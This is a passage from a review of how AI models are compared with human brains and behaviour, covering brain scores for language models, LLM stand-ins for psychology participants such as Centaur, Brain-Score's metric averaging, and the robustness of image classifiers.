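Nastase also objected that the three datasets are small and unusual. Short passages and isolated sentences may reveal little of what a language model adds. The researchers analysed only brain areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of nonwords, and these areas might respond strongly to every sentence with little variation between them. Hadidi and colleagues accept that their simple features might do less well elsewhere in the brain. They add that a large model can overfit when it has only a few hundred noisy responses to learn from,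 which puts it at a disadvantage against a baseline with a handful of features.

Larger datasets give more support to the link between brain scores and next-word prediction. Nastase cites a study by Caucheteux and King that found this link in fMRI data from 100 people and magnetoencephalography data from 95. The evidence is still mixed. In *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that training consistently raised brain scores, but that how well a model predicted words was a poor guide to its score.

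Even a reliable link would not establish that the brain works by predicting words. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2024) offers the alternative explanation that learning to predict words leads a network to discover features useful for many language tasks. The brain could use similar features without having learned them through prediction.

### Tests of training language

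*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) tested whether a model's brain score depends on what the model has learned. It should depend little on this if length and position explain everything. On the 243 sentences of Pereira2018's second experiment, three models trained on protein sequences scored 0.03 or less, against 0.23 for the weakest text model. The main results also held after the brain data were reduced to 50 dimensions, so they did not depend on the large number of voxels. Debiased CKA and a measure that compares the distances within each system also showed a correspondence between the brain and the model with the highest brain score.

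These checks do not address the main criticism. Parra used five "80/20 splits" that appear to be random, did not say whether sentences from one passage stayed together, and did not fit a length and position baseline. A different similarity measure can pick up the same confound. Removing the models' position information lowered the scores sharply. Parra takes this as evidence that linguistic structure matters, but a position confound would have the same effect. The comparison with protein models shows that training on text matters, but proteins are too unlike text for it to show what kind of training is needed.

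A later study, *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026), is better designed to answer the question. Parra trained 25 copies of a small GPT-2 from scratch, five on simple English stories and 20 on four kinds of computer code, and compared them with untrained copies. The splits kept each passage or story together, except on Tuckute2024, a fourth dataset, which has 1,000 unrelated sentences. The scores below are raw correlations averaged over all layers, so Parra could not favour a model by picking its best layer.

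| Dataset | Untrained | Code | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018, 243 sentences | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Tuckute2024 | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Blank2014 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Fedorenko2016 | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

On the first two datasets, models trained on English scored clearly higher than models trained on code, which scored almost the same as models with random weights. Every English model also scored higher than every untrained model on these datasets, but with only three untrained models, the difference was not significant after correction. On Blank2014 and Fedorenko2016, English training had no reliable advantage over code training. Untrained models score more than twice as high on Tuckute2024 as English models do on Pereira2018, so a raw correlation is hard to interpret without the untrained score from the same dataset.

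Parra also retrained the model on stories in which an invented word replaced each content word. This model had never seen the test sentences' content words in use, yet it scored 0.115 on Pereira2018, against 0.107 for the model trained on the original stories. Shuffling the word order in the training stories made no detectable difference either. The gain from English therefore doesn't seem to depend on knowing what the content words mean or on learning normal word order. It might come from function words such as "the" and "of", or from representing length and position more clearly than an untrained model does. Parra did not fit length and position separately, so the study can't rule out the second possibility.

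Sentence length and position alone don't readily explain why two models score best on different languages. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) reports that Baichuan2-7B, a model trained mainly on Chinese, scored 0.85 on Chinese, 0.59 on English and 0.54 on French. LLaMA-2-7B scored best on English and worst on Chinese. The sentences in a recording have the same length and position for both models, so a difference between the models must reflect something else as well.

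There is therefore fairly good evidence, at least on some datasets, that learning a language helps a model predict brain responses to it. The evidence that models and brains share computations is much weaker. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, tested language models against stricter criteria for structural alignment, and none passed once the analysis included controls. A more informative test would use hours of natural stories per person, hold out whole stories, and measure how much a trained model improves predictions beyond position, word rate and static embeddings. If the gain were large, researchers could alter the stories' word order or context and check whether the model predicts how the brain's response changes.

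## Language models that imitate human choices: majority, proportion and likelihood

Brain scores compare internal activity, but many researchers only need a language model to answer as people would. They give the model a survey or an experiment's script, often with a description of a participant, and use its answers as a cheap substitute for human data. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results so far. Simulated and real effects correlate strongly across dozens to hundreds of studies, but simulated samples can vary less than human ones, get effect sizes wrong, and drift from the participant description.

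### Five ways to score a stand-in

Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a survey question and 40% answer no. Model A always answers yes. Model B answers yes 45% of the time.

| Score | People | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | yes | yes | no | A |
| Error in the proportion of yes answers | | 0.40 | 0.15 | B |
| Spread (variance of the answers) | 0.24 | 0 | 0.25 | B |
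| Negative log-likelihood (NLL) | 0.67 at best | infinite | 0.72 | B |

Model A scores higher than B on majority match. It also agrees more often with a randomly chosen person, 60% of the time compared with 49% for B. But copies of A would all answer a survey the same way.

Spread has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't depend on which answer is more popular. If people answer yes 60% of the time, a model that answers yes 40% of the time matches their spread exactly but gets the majority answer wrong.

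Model A's NLL is infinite because it assigns zero probability to an answer that 40% of people chose. If it answered yes 99% of the time instead, its NLL would still be 1.85. Model B has a far better NLL and beats A on three of the four scores. But a coin flip predicts people's answers better than B does, with an NLL of 0.69 and a proportion error of 0.10.

A fifth approach is to check whether the model reproduces a known psychological effect, which requires at least two experimental conditions. Suppose a change of wording lowers the share of people who say yes from 60% to 40%. Model A switches from always answering yes to always answering no, while model B answers yes 45% of the time with either wording. A shows the effect in the right direction but five times as large as in people, and B doesn't show it at all.

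Deng and colleagues score each quantity as

score = 1 − |a − h| / R

where a is the model's value, h is the human value and R is the range of possible values. For a difference between two proportions, R is 2. The human difference is −0.2, A's is −1 and B's is 0, so A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.90 for an effect it doesn't have. Their benchmark also includes checks on the order of the conditions, which B would presumably fail.

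### Centaur's training and held-out tests

Centaur is the best-known attempt to imitate human choices. To build it, Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on Psych-101, which contains transcripts of 160 psychology experiments with 60,092 participants and 10.7 million choices. Each transcript gives the instructions and then, trial by trial, what one participant saw and chose. The researchers kept Llama's weights fixed and trained small additional matrices, equal to 0.15% of its parameters, to predict the participants' responses.

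Binz and colleagues held out 10% of the participants for testing. Centaur predicted these participants' choices better than specialised cognitive models did in all but one experiment. The researchers then tested Centaur on experiments that were not in the training data. The table gives the NLL for three of these experiments.

| Experiment | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
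| Two-step task with magic carpets | the cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Maggie's farm | a choice among three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | the whole domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Random guessing scores 0.69 with two options and 1.10 with three. Llama and the cognitive model are therefore only slightly better than guessing in the carpet experiment, where each choice has two options. The cognitive model's 0.98 on Maggie's farm is also a weak baseline, because the model didn't transfer well to the new task. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that researchers normally fit cognitive models to each participant and test them on that person's remaining trials, so testing them on new people puts them at a disadvantage.

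### Predicting a choice and making one

In all these tests, Centaur received the participant's real choices up to the trial it had to predict, whereas a model standing in for a participant can use only its own earlier choices.

A model can predict a person's choices well without behaving like that person when it plays by itself. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The left machine pays more often at first, then the right one does, and the person switches once, shortly after the change. A model that always assigns a 95% probability to repeating the last choice predicts 98 of the 99 later choices correctly, with an NLL of 0.08. When the model plays by itself, it switches about once every 20 trials, whether or not the machine is paying.

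Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on a task like this, with payout chances of 80% and 20% that swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama, but it responded weakly to the swap when it played alone. In some runs it chose the first machine every time, and in others it seemed to switch at random. Llama's play looked more like the expected reversal. The comparison data came from a simple learning model, not from people, so this test shows a gap between Centaur's prediction and its play more clearly than a gap between Centaur and humans.

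The other two tests used human data. In the horizon task, participants make four forced choices between two slot machines and then get either one free choice or six. People explore more when they have six, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model, but when it played the task itself, it didn't show this increase in exploration. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, participants work out a hidden sorting rule that changes without warning. Centaur had not trained on this test, and a specialised model beat it at both prediction and play. Centaur kept using old rules, and abandoned correct ones, much more often than people do.

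Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the horizon task by itself and reported success. It earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored the less familiar machine at a similar level. Both findings may be right, because a model can earn as much as people and explore as much overall without showing the effect the task was designed to measure, which is greater exploration when more choices remain. *CogJev* (2026) describes a later benchmark that scores prediction and independent play separately for the horizon and card-sorting tasks.

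### Removing the instructions

Another group of critics asked whether Centaur uses the description of the task at all. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), researchers at Zhejiang University altered the transcripts of the four tasks on which Centaur predicted people best. One version had no instructions, another kept only the sequence of keys the participant pressed, and a third replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time.

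Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks both when it had no instructions and when it had the misleading order. When it had only the key presses, it beat them on two. It did best on every task with the original instructions, so it does make some use of them.

The test with key presses is the most damaging of the three. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, and a model can learn such habits without information about the task. A lower NLL than a cognitive model's is therefore weak evidence that Centaur has captured how people do the task. Xie and Zhu reached a similar conclusion in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. When they removed the task, Centaur beat specialised models, but when they removed the history of choices on other tasks, it did worse than such models.

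The misleading instruction is a weaker test. The participants never received it, and the transcript shows them pressing other keys, so a good model should predict choices that don't follow it. A more informative test would be to give Centaur the instruction, let it choose on its own, and see whether it answers J.

Jeffery Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. The critics complain that it recalls too many digits and responds with superhuman speed (Science, 2025).

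Response times had seemed to be one of Centaur's strengths. Binz and colleagues used its uncertainty about each choice to predict how long people took to make it, and the regression explained 87% of the variance, compared with 75% using Llama's uncertainty. But they fitted the regression to human times, so it could predict those times well even if the times Centaur produces when it acts as a participant are impossibly short.

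*Centaur: A model without a theory* also objects that even a perfect imitation might not explain anything about the mind. Binz partly agreed, telling The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet point to a new theory, "at least not out of the box".

The Centaur paper gives an example of how such a model could help. In one experiment, people chose between two products on the basis of expert ratings. Binz and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, propose a strategy people might be using, and turned it into a simple cognitive model. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the simple model didn't. These showed that people sometimes preferred a product with fewer good ratings if a more reliable expert liked it. After they revised the simple model to allow for this, it fitted the data as well as Centaur did. The simple model provides the explanation, and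 Centaur only has to predict well enough to show where the simple model is wrong.

### What training an assistant does to the score

Most studies with simulated participants use chat assistants. Developers make these by post-training a base model, which has only learned to continue text, to follow requests or reason step by step. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of post-training by comparing base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions. They used Psych-201, which succeeds Psych-101 and contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants.

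The base model predicted people better in almost every pair. On average, the difference in NLL was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models extended to handle images. These effects are small but growing. For instruction-following models in the Qwen family, the gap rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models improved over the same generations.

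One possible reason is that assistants are overconfident, like model A. If 60% of people say yes, a model that raises its probability of yes from 0.60 to 0.95 gets a worse NLL, but its top answer and accuracy stay the same. The researchers found that accuracy also fell, so post-training must also change which answer the model gives the highest probability. The decline was largest in language and reasoning experiments. For reasoning, they suggest that training towards correct answers overwrites human biases that the base model had learned.

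Many researchers try to make an assistant more human-like by describing the participant in the prompt. Binz's group added age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers where available. The effect on predictions ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, and was no better in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. Earlier studies had found that such descriptions can produce realistic results for whole populations, but this doesn't require accurate predictions for individuals. If 60% of people say yes, a model that gives every person a 60% chance of saying yes gets the proportion right, even though it doesn't distinguish the people who say yes from those who say no.

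Centaur is also a post-trained model, and it predicted people better than its base model by 0.28 standard deviations on experiments outside its training data. This suggests that post-training doesn't have to make models less human-like, and that the effect depends on what developers train for. It is also the group's best evidence that Centaur didn't merely learn its training experiments. But the score again measures how well Centaur predicts people from their own histories, so it doesn't address the criticism of how Centaur behaves on its own.

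### The right effect with the wrong errors

A good likelihood score can hide a missing effect, as the horizon task showed. Scoring by known effects can also mislead, because a model can reproduce an effect and still make very different mistakes from people. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 classic psychology tasks to 54 open models and compared the results with published human data.

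In the 2-back task, participants see a series of letters and report whether the current one matches the letter two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which match a letter at the wrong distance. Both people and models respond "match" to lures more often than to ordinary non-matching letters, so the models pass a test of the effect's direction. But the models respond "match" to 33% of the ordinary letters, compared with 7% for people. Their "match" rates for real matches and lures differ by only 5 percentage points, compared with 37 for people.

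In the Stroop task, participants name the colour in which a colour word is shown. When the word and the colour conflict, people's accuracy drops from 98% to 93%, and the models' from 93% to 56%. In most of their errors, the models answer with the word itself. A table that recorded only whether each model shows Stroop interference would count the models as matching people, despite their larger drop in accuracy.

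| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 2-back: false alarms on ordinary letters | 7% | 33% |
| Stroop: rise in errors when word and colour conflict | 5 points | 37 points |
| Digit span: nine digits, forwards | 33% | 75% |
| Digit span: three digits, backwards | 96% | 61% |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.71 | 0.57 |

How well the models' confidence predicted their accuracy depends on the measure of confidence. Their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, but the probabilities they gave to their answers were about as good a guide as people's stated confidence. In a separate task, 37 of the 54 models placed the same wager every time, including some that classified the items accurately.

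Larger models were not consistently closer to people. However, 51 of the 54 models had to answer without reasoning first, and in the 2-back task only the three that could reason separated matches from lures better than people did. The text versions also change what the tasks measure, because the earlier letters and digits stay visible to the model. Its errors therefore can't be failures of memory in the human sense, and its success on long lists isn't evidence of a large memory.

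A model can also match human performance while doing the task differently. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) reports that many AI agents came close to human performance on short cognitive tasks, but details of how they did the tasks still distinguished them from humans. In a related result from a new experiment, Hou's image models trained on human choices predicted specific errors better than those trained on correct labels, but were mostly worse at predicting people's choices overall.

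### Majority, rate and uncertainty on social norms

Unlike many classic tasks, questions about manners have no correct answer, so it matters more whether a model captures disagreement. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, wrote scenarios that set a cultural norm against a personal preference. At a meal in India, for instance, a guest can wait for the host or start while the food is hot. They collected 4,098 judgements from 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants reported both what they would do and what would be socially appropriate.

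The researchers compared six language models with these answers in three main ways. Majority alignment checks whether the model picks the more common human answer. Rate alignment is the average error in the proportion of answers that favour the preference. Uncertainty alignment checks whether a model's answers vary most on the scenarios that divide people when it plays different kinds of participant.

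GPT-5.4-mini did best on majority alignment. Qwen also matched the majority well on what people would do themselves, but its rate error on that question was one of the two highest. On social appropriateness, Qwen had the highest rate error and DeepSeek had the lowest. Qwen seems to behave somewhat like model A. It follows the norm so often that it usually agrees with the majority, but it leaves out many of the minority's choices.

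On uncertainty, GPT-5.4-mini came first and Qwen second, so Qwen ranks near the top on two scores and near the bottom on the third. The best correlation was only 0.24. Correlation doesn't measure how much a model varies, so a model could vary most where people disagree most and still vary far too little.

The results of describing the participant were again mixed. It reduced Qwen's rate error from 0.188 to 0.146 but raised DeepSeek's from 0.092 to 0.128. DeepSeek's lower figure may be close to the best possible, because there were only about 33 human answers to each of the two questions in each of the 63 scenarios. If the true split were 60/40, even a model that predicted it exactly would differ from the observed proportion by about 0.07 on average. The noise would be larger if the researchers computed the rates separately by country.

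People disagreed most about scenarios set in their own country. A benchmark that assigns one correct answer to each country would therefore be least accurate about the people who know that country best.

### Comparing trade-offs

A model can match the average answer while reversing the difference between groups. Suppose married people work 200 minutes a day and unmarried people 300, with equal numbers of each. A model that swaps the two figures still gets the correct average of 250 minutes.

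XChoice is a method for detecting such errors. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *XChoice*, applied it to a survey of how 4,307 Americans divide their day between work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and everything else. They gave five language models each person's age, education, earnings, sex, marital status and race, and asked for a division of the 1,440 minutes. They then fitted the same formula to the human and the simulated days:

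share of activity j = (θⱼ · X) / Σₖ (θₖ · X)

Here X is the list of a person's characteristics, and θⱼ is a set of weights describing how each characteristic affects the time spent on activity j. The analysis compares the human weights with the model's.

Qi and colleagues compare the models' weights with people's using cosine similarity, which measures whether the weights have the same pattern, and mean deviation, which measures how far apart they are. Claude 3.7 came closest to people on both, with a cosine of 0.78 for work and a mean deviation of 0.094. But the two measures rank DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o differently. GPT-4o's cosine was moderately positive for all three activities, while DeepSeek's was negative for two of them, yet DeepSeek had a slightly smaller mean deviation (0.126 versus 0.128).

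Small weights can produce this disagreement. If the human weights are 0.2 and −0.2, a model with weights of −0.01 and 0.01 has exactly the wrong pattern. Its deviation is 0.21, which is lower than the 0.30 for a model with weights of 0.5 and −0.5, even though that model has exactly the right pattern.

The largest reliable differences concerned marital status and Black respondents. Being Black had a positive weight for leisure in the human data (0.164) but a negative weight in DeepSeek-V3 (−0.119), Claude 3.7 (−0.100) and GPT-4o (−0.053). Comparing overall averages could hide this difference completely.

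The exact numbers are uncertain for two reasons. About 42% of the total deviation comes from the weights for Pacific Islanders and Native Americans, groups that Qi and colleagues consider too small for stable estimates. They also set all the weights for "everything else" to zero as a reference point. Under the published formula, this would give that category no time, although people spend an average of 349 minutes a day on it. Either the formula fits the data badly or the weights come from a somewhat different formula. Comparing each group's average minutes, which doesn't depend on the formula, would show whether the reversals for Black respondents are real.

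## Brain-Score: what happens when dozens of metrics are averaged

Averaging over metrics can hide differences between models. The best-known case is Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by how well they match brain recordings and behaviour. It began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project at MIT and, according to MIT Quest's *Brain-Score*, now covers dozens of datasets and accepts language models as well as vision models. The studies below concern vision, where Brain-Score started.

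### How Brain-Score computes a total

Brain-Score's *Benchmarks* explains that, for each benchmark, the software repeats an experiment on the model, compares the results with data from people or monkeys, and scales the score so that 1 is the noise ceiling. An example accompanying Brain-Score's code uses recordings from macaque IT cortex. The model's correlation is 0.225 and the ceiling is 0.816, a ratio of 0.276. The reported score is the square of that ratio, 0.076.

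Squaring doesn't change the order of models on one benchmark, but it changes the gaps between them. Ratios of 0.8 and 0.9 become 0.64 and 0.81, a gap of 0.17, while 0.2 and 0.3 become 0.04 and 0.09, a gap of 0.05. These gaps can affect the overall ranking once the platform averages the score with others.

The averaging is nested. When Ahlert and colleagues analysed the leaderboard in 2024, the total was the mean of a behavioural score B and a neural score, and the neural score was itself the mean of four brain areas:

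total = ½ B + ½ × (V1 + V2 + V4 + IT) / 4

Behaviour has half the weight in the total score, and each brain area has an eighth. Each area's score combines several metrics. A separate group of engineering metrics, such as ImageNet accuracy, doesn't count towards the total.

The set of metrics has grown quickly. In *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019), the total was the mean of four scores: behaviour, V4, IT and the timing of neural responses. CORnet-S had a higher total than earlier models, although Geirhos and colleagues later found that its errors matched people's no better than ResNet-50's did. A competition in 2022 used 33 benchmarks, according to *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022). By 2024 the leaderboard had 51 metrics and 241 vision models.

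### How little the metrics agree

Ahlert and colleagues computed the Spearman correlation between every pair of 69 metrics, using the 80 models that had scores on all of them. The average correlation was 0.198. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two metrics with this correlation rank two random models in the same order around 57% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated metrics. Two smaller comparisons in the same study gave average correlations of 0.17 and 0.21.

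Some of the metrics form clusters that the average doesn't show. Behavioural metrics correlated strongly with one another, especially those that used the model-vs-human images. V4 metrics also agreed more with one another than with other metrics, as did IT metrics.

The researchers then added two metrics from outside Brain-Score: accuracy on the odd-one-out task and attention-map similarity, which compares the image regions a model relies on with the regions people consider important. The roughly 500,000 human maps came from online workers, not an eye tracker.

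Odd-one-out accuracy is a behavioural measure, but it correlated more with the V1 metrics than with other behavioural metrics or the IT metrics. Attention-map similarity did not correlate significantly with any other metric.

Both results come from only 42 models, and 25 of those belong to three families of closely related networks. The researchers also corrected strictly for the number of comparisons, so a correlation had to reach about 0.49 to count as significant. The test could therefore have missed a moderate correlation between attention-map similarity and another metric.

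### Why the total mostly reflects behaviour

A score affects the ranking only to the extent that models differ on it. If every model had the same neural score, the behavioural score alone would determine the order, regardless of the official weights.

On Brain-Score, behavioural scores explained 95.25% of the variance in the total score, and neural scores explained 33.33%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because the two scores are correlated. If they are squared correlations with the total, behavioural scores varied almost four times as much as neural scores. The top two models on the leaderboard ranked only 71st and 75th on neural scores.

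Such an average can rise while one of its component scores falls. If a new model gains 0.10 on behaviour and loses 0.20 on IT, its total still rises by 0.025. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) found evidence of such a decline in IT. It applied Brain-Score's method to other IT recordings, and predictions got worse as ImageNet accuracy improved across 135 networks. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that on three benchmarks, similarity to primates has levelled off or fallen as networks approach or exceed human accuracy.

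Missing scores distort the ranking further. Only 88 of the 241 models had a score on every metric that counted. Most had nonzero scores on 50, 33, 30 or 5 of the 51 metrics, probably because their submitters did not rerun them when new metrics were added. If missing scores are averaged in as zeros, they lower a model's average because of metrics it was never run on.

### Three ways to combine the same scores

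Ahlert and colleagues compared the ordinary mean with two alternatives. The standardised mean rescales each metric to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across models, then averages the results. Mean rank averages each model's rank across the metrics.

In the following invented example, each rule picks a different winner from three models and three equally weighted metrics.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
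|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| V1 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| IT | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Mean ↑ | **0.520** | 0.440 | 0.447 |
| Standardised mean ↑ | −0.29 | −0.07 | **0.36** |
| Mean rank ↓ | 2.33 | **1.67** | 2.00 |

Model A wins on the ordinary mean because it leads by 0.30 on behaviour. It comes last on the other two metrics, but the models are within 0.06 of one another on both. Standardising makes C's lead of 0.05 on IT count almost as much as A's lead on behaviour, so C wins. Mean rank ignores the size of the leads, so B wins by narrowly beating C on behaviour and V1, even though C beats B by a larger margin on IT.

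Another drawback of the standardised mean is that a model's score depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. If A's developers withdraw it, B overtakes C, although neither model's results have changed. With only two models left, the better one on each metric scores 1 and the other −1, and B is better on two of the three metrics. On the ordinary mean, C is ahead of B with or without A.

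On the real leaderboard, the standardised mean gave nearly the original ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Behaviour still dominated because a few models had extreme neural scores. These outliers increased the standard deviation, so rescaling left the other models' neural scores close together. Mean rank is not sensitive to outliers, and its correlation with the original ranking was only 0.47. If the researchers ranked the models on each metric separately, as their description suggests, using mean rank also removed behaviour's guaranteed half of the weight.

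Ahlert and colleagues say the changes in the models' order are arguably not "dramatic". That is fair for the standardised mean, but a correlation of 0.47 means many models moved a long way. They add that the choice of averaging method could matter a lot to anyone who correlates Brain-Score totals with something else.

None of these rules quite fits the platform's reason for averaging. *Integrative Benchmarks* says that the best model should account for all the neural and behavioural data, but a mean lets a model offset failure on one metric with success on another. Ranking models by their worst score would follow the principle more closely, and in the example B would win with 0.41. But the hardest or worst-calibrated metric would then determine the ranking. On Brain-Score that might well be V2, where scores are much lower than in the other areas.

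### Many kinds of similarity, or faulty metrics?

Ahlert and colleagues conclude that similarity to human perception probably has many dimensions. A network could make human-like errors, for instance, while its early layers respond quite differently from V1. They note that this conclusion depends on all the metrics being sound. The correlations would also be low if some metrics measured something other than what their designers intended. Noise also lowers the correlations. If half of the variance in each of two metrics were noise, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.20.

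A table of correlations can't distinguish between these explanations, but an experiment on a single metric can show whether that metric is sound. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, ran such an experiment on the dataset from the code example above. For that dataset, macaques had viewed objects from eight categories, in various poses on random backgrounds. The random backgrounds were meant to make the score reflect how a network represents the object.

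Malhotra and Bowers fitted the usual linear map from network activity to IT neurons, then tested it on 168 pairs of images. Each pair showed the same object from the same viewpoint on different backgrounds. In the control condition, the network received the image the monkey had seen. In the swap condition, it received the other image, and the researchers used its activity to predict the monkey's response to the original.

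After the swap, the variance explained fell by more than half in the four networks tested, which means the correlation fell by more than 29%. The swap would have made little difference if the predictions depended only on the object, so much of the score came from features that weren't part of the object. Malhotra and Bowers warn that even the remainder may not reflect object recognition, because the object has the same texture in both images and many networks rely on texture more than people do.

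This is good evidence against treating the IT score as a measure of object recognition, but weaker evidence against the networks as models of IT. If IT neurons respond to backgrounds, a good model should too, and its predictions would also get worse after the swap. Comparing the monkeys' own responses to the two images in each pair would help test this. If those responses differ as much as the networks' predictions do, the networks should be that sensitive to the background.

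Researchers have begun to raise similar questions about other parts of the platform. MIT Quest's list of recent work includes a 2026 paper by Dujmović and colleagues on Gestalt processing, the grouping of parts into wholes. Its title states that networks can do well on a Brain-Score benchmark for this ability without human-like Gestalt processing. Prince (2025) proposes a stricter test for neural predictions, called parametric neural control, because flexible fitting can give high scores to networks with the wrong features.

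The right fix depends on why the metrics disagree. If they capture different aspects of similarity, it makes sense to report them all separately. If one is faulty, researchers have to fix or remove it, since all three ways of averaging would still count it. Ahlert and colleagues also ask whether a high IT score should count for less when the model does badly on V1 and V2, because the model may have reached the right result in the wrong way.

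### The case for a shared benchmark

Brain-Score's founders had good reasons to combine the tests. In *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020) write that researchers usually defined a narrow problem and built a model for it, so nobody could tell which model was better overall. Brain-Score requires every model to take images as input, specify which of its layers correspond to which brain areas, and attempt the same tasks as the people or monkeys. These requirements make it harder for researchers to choose a favourable test or to switch layers for each dataset.

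Brain-Score's creators weighted all scores equally because any other choice seemed arbitrary at the time, and they hoped the platform would start a debate about which benchmarks matter most. To discourage overfitting, they proposed limiting how often developers could see their test scores and continually adding new benchmarks. A 2024 Brain-Score competition offered prizes of up to $3,000 for the benchmarks on which existing models scored worst.

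The critics also relied on Brain-Score. Ahlert and colleagues could compare so many metrics because Brain-Score had already run the same models on them, and Malhotra and Bowers used its code for their experiment. BERG's *brainscore vision* describes a practical use for the submitted models, a toolbox in which hundreds of them simulate neural responses to images.

There is a statistical argument for averaging as well. For k standardised metrics with an average correlation of r, the standard formula for the reliability of their mean is

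reliability = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

With 69 metrics and an average correlation of 0.198 between them, the reliability of their average is 0.94. Another 69 metrics of the same kind would therefore rank the models almost identically, even though individual metrics barely agree with each other. Metrics of a different kind might not, because a large cluster of metrics from one behavioural dataset can make an average very stable without making it a better guide to other aspects of vision.

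A test outside the benchmark is more informative about that. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) measured how well the texture representations of 12 networks grouped images into human-labelled categories such as striped and scaly. Performance did not correlate significantly with the average Brain-Score, the neural or behavioural score, or the score for any brain area. For IT, the correlation was −0.10. One might expect high-scoring networks to do better, because the brain areas that Brain-Score covers probably contribute to this ability. With only 12 networks, however, a correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

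## Robust image classifiers: does resisting attack go with seeing as people do?

A high Brain-Score might have practical value. An attacker who knows how an image classifier works can often change its answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example, and call a classifier robust if such alterations seldom change its answer. These alterations rarely fool people, so a classifier that processes images more as people do might be harder to fool.

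The usual defence is adversarial training, which means training the classifier on such images. A budget limits how far the attacker may change the image. On RobustBench, a leaderboard for robust classifiers, the usual ImageNet budget allows each colour value to change by up to 4 steps out of 255.

### Does similarity bring robustness?

In 2023, Joel Dapello, Kohitij Kar and colleagues trained a network to recognise objects while also making one of its layers respond like neurons in a monkey's IT cortex. MIT News' *When computer vision works more like a brain* reports that the layer also became a better match for a second monkey's neurons. The network's errors were more like people's than those of a similar network trained without the recordings, and it identified more images correctly under attack, though stronger attacks still fooled it. This is good evidence that training a network to match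 neural recordings can add some robustness, but it doesn't show that any network with a high similarity score will be robust.

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) compared 491 vision models with over 425,000 human similarity judgements, then tested how well each model learned new categories from a few examples. The relation was U-shaped. The models most similar to people did best, and the least similar did better than those in the middle.

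Their explanation imagines a teacher who describes a new object by answering questions such as "is it closer to a cat than to a car?" A student who arranges objects differently will find a share ε of the answers wrong. The useful information in each answer, in bits, is then

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

and the student needs at least 1/C answers for every useful bit. That is 1.9 answers if ε is 0.1, and 34 if ε is 0.4. At 0.9 it is 1.9 again, because a student who knows that most answers are reversed can reverse them back. The theory therefore puts the worst point at 50% agreement. The middle group in the data was the five models nearest the average, which may be somewhere else, so the U-shape is only loose support for the theory.

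Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that the models most similar to people also did best on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks tend to get wrong. They call these photographs natural adversarial examples, although nobody has altered them to fool a network. When they measured similarity by Pearson correlation, the five most similar models averaged 60% accuracy, the middle five 10% and the five least similar 31%. The link remained after they corrected for ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained networks towards human judgements, which improved results on the same photographs and on tests where the training and test images show different subtypes of a category. Both studies show that similarity can help with difficult or unfamiliar photographs, which is a different problem from resisting an attacker.

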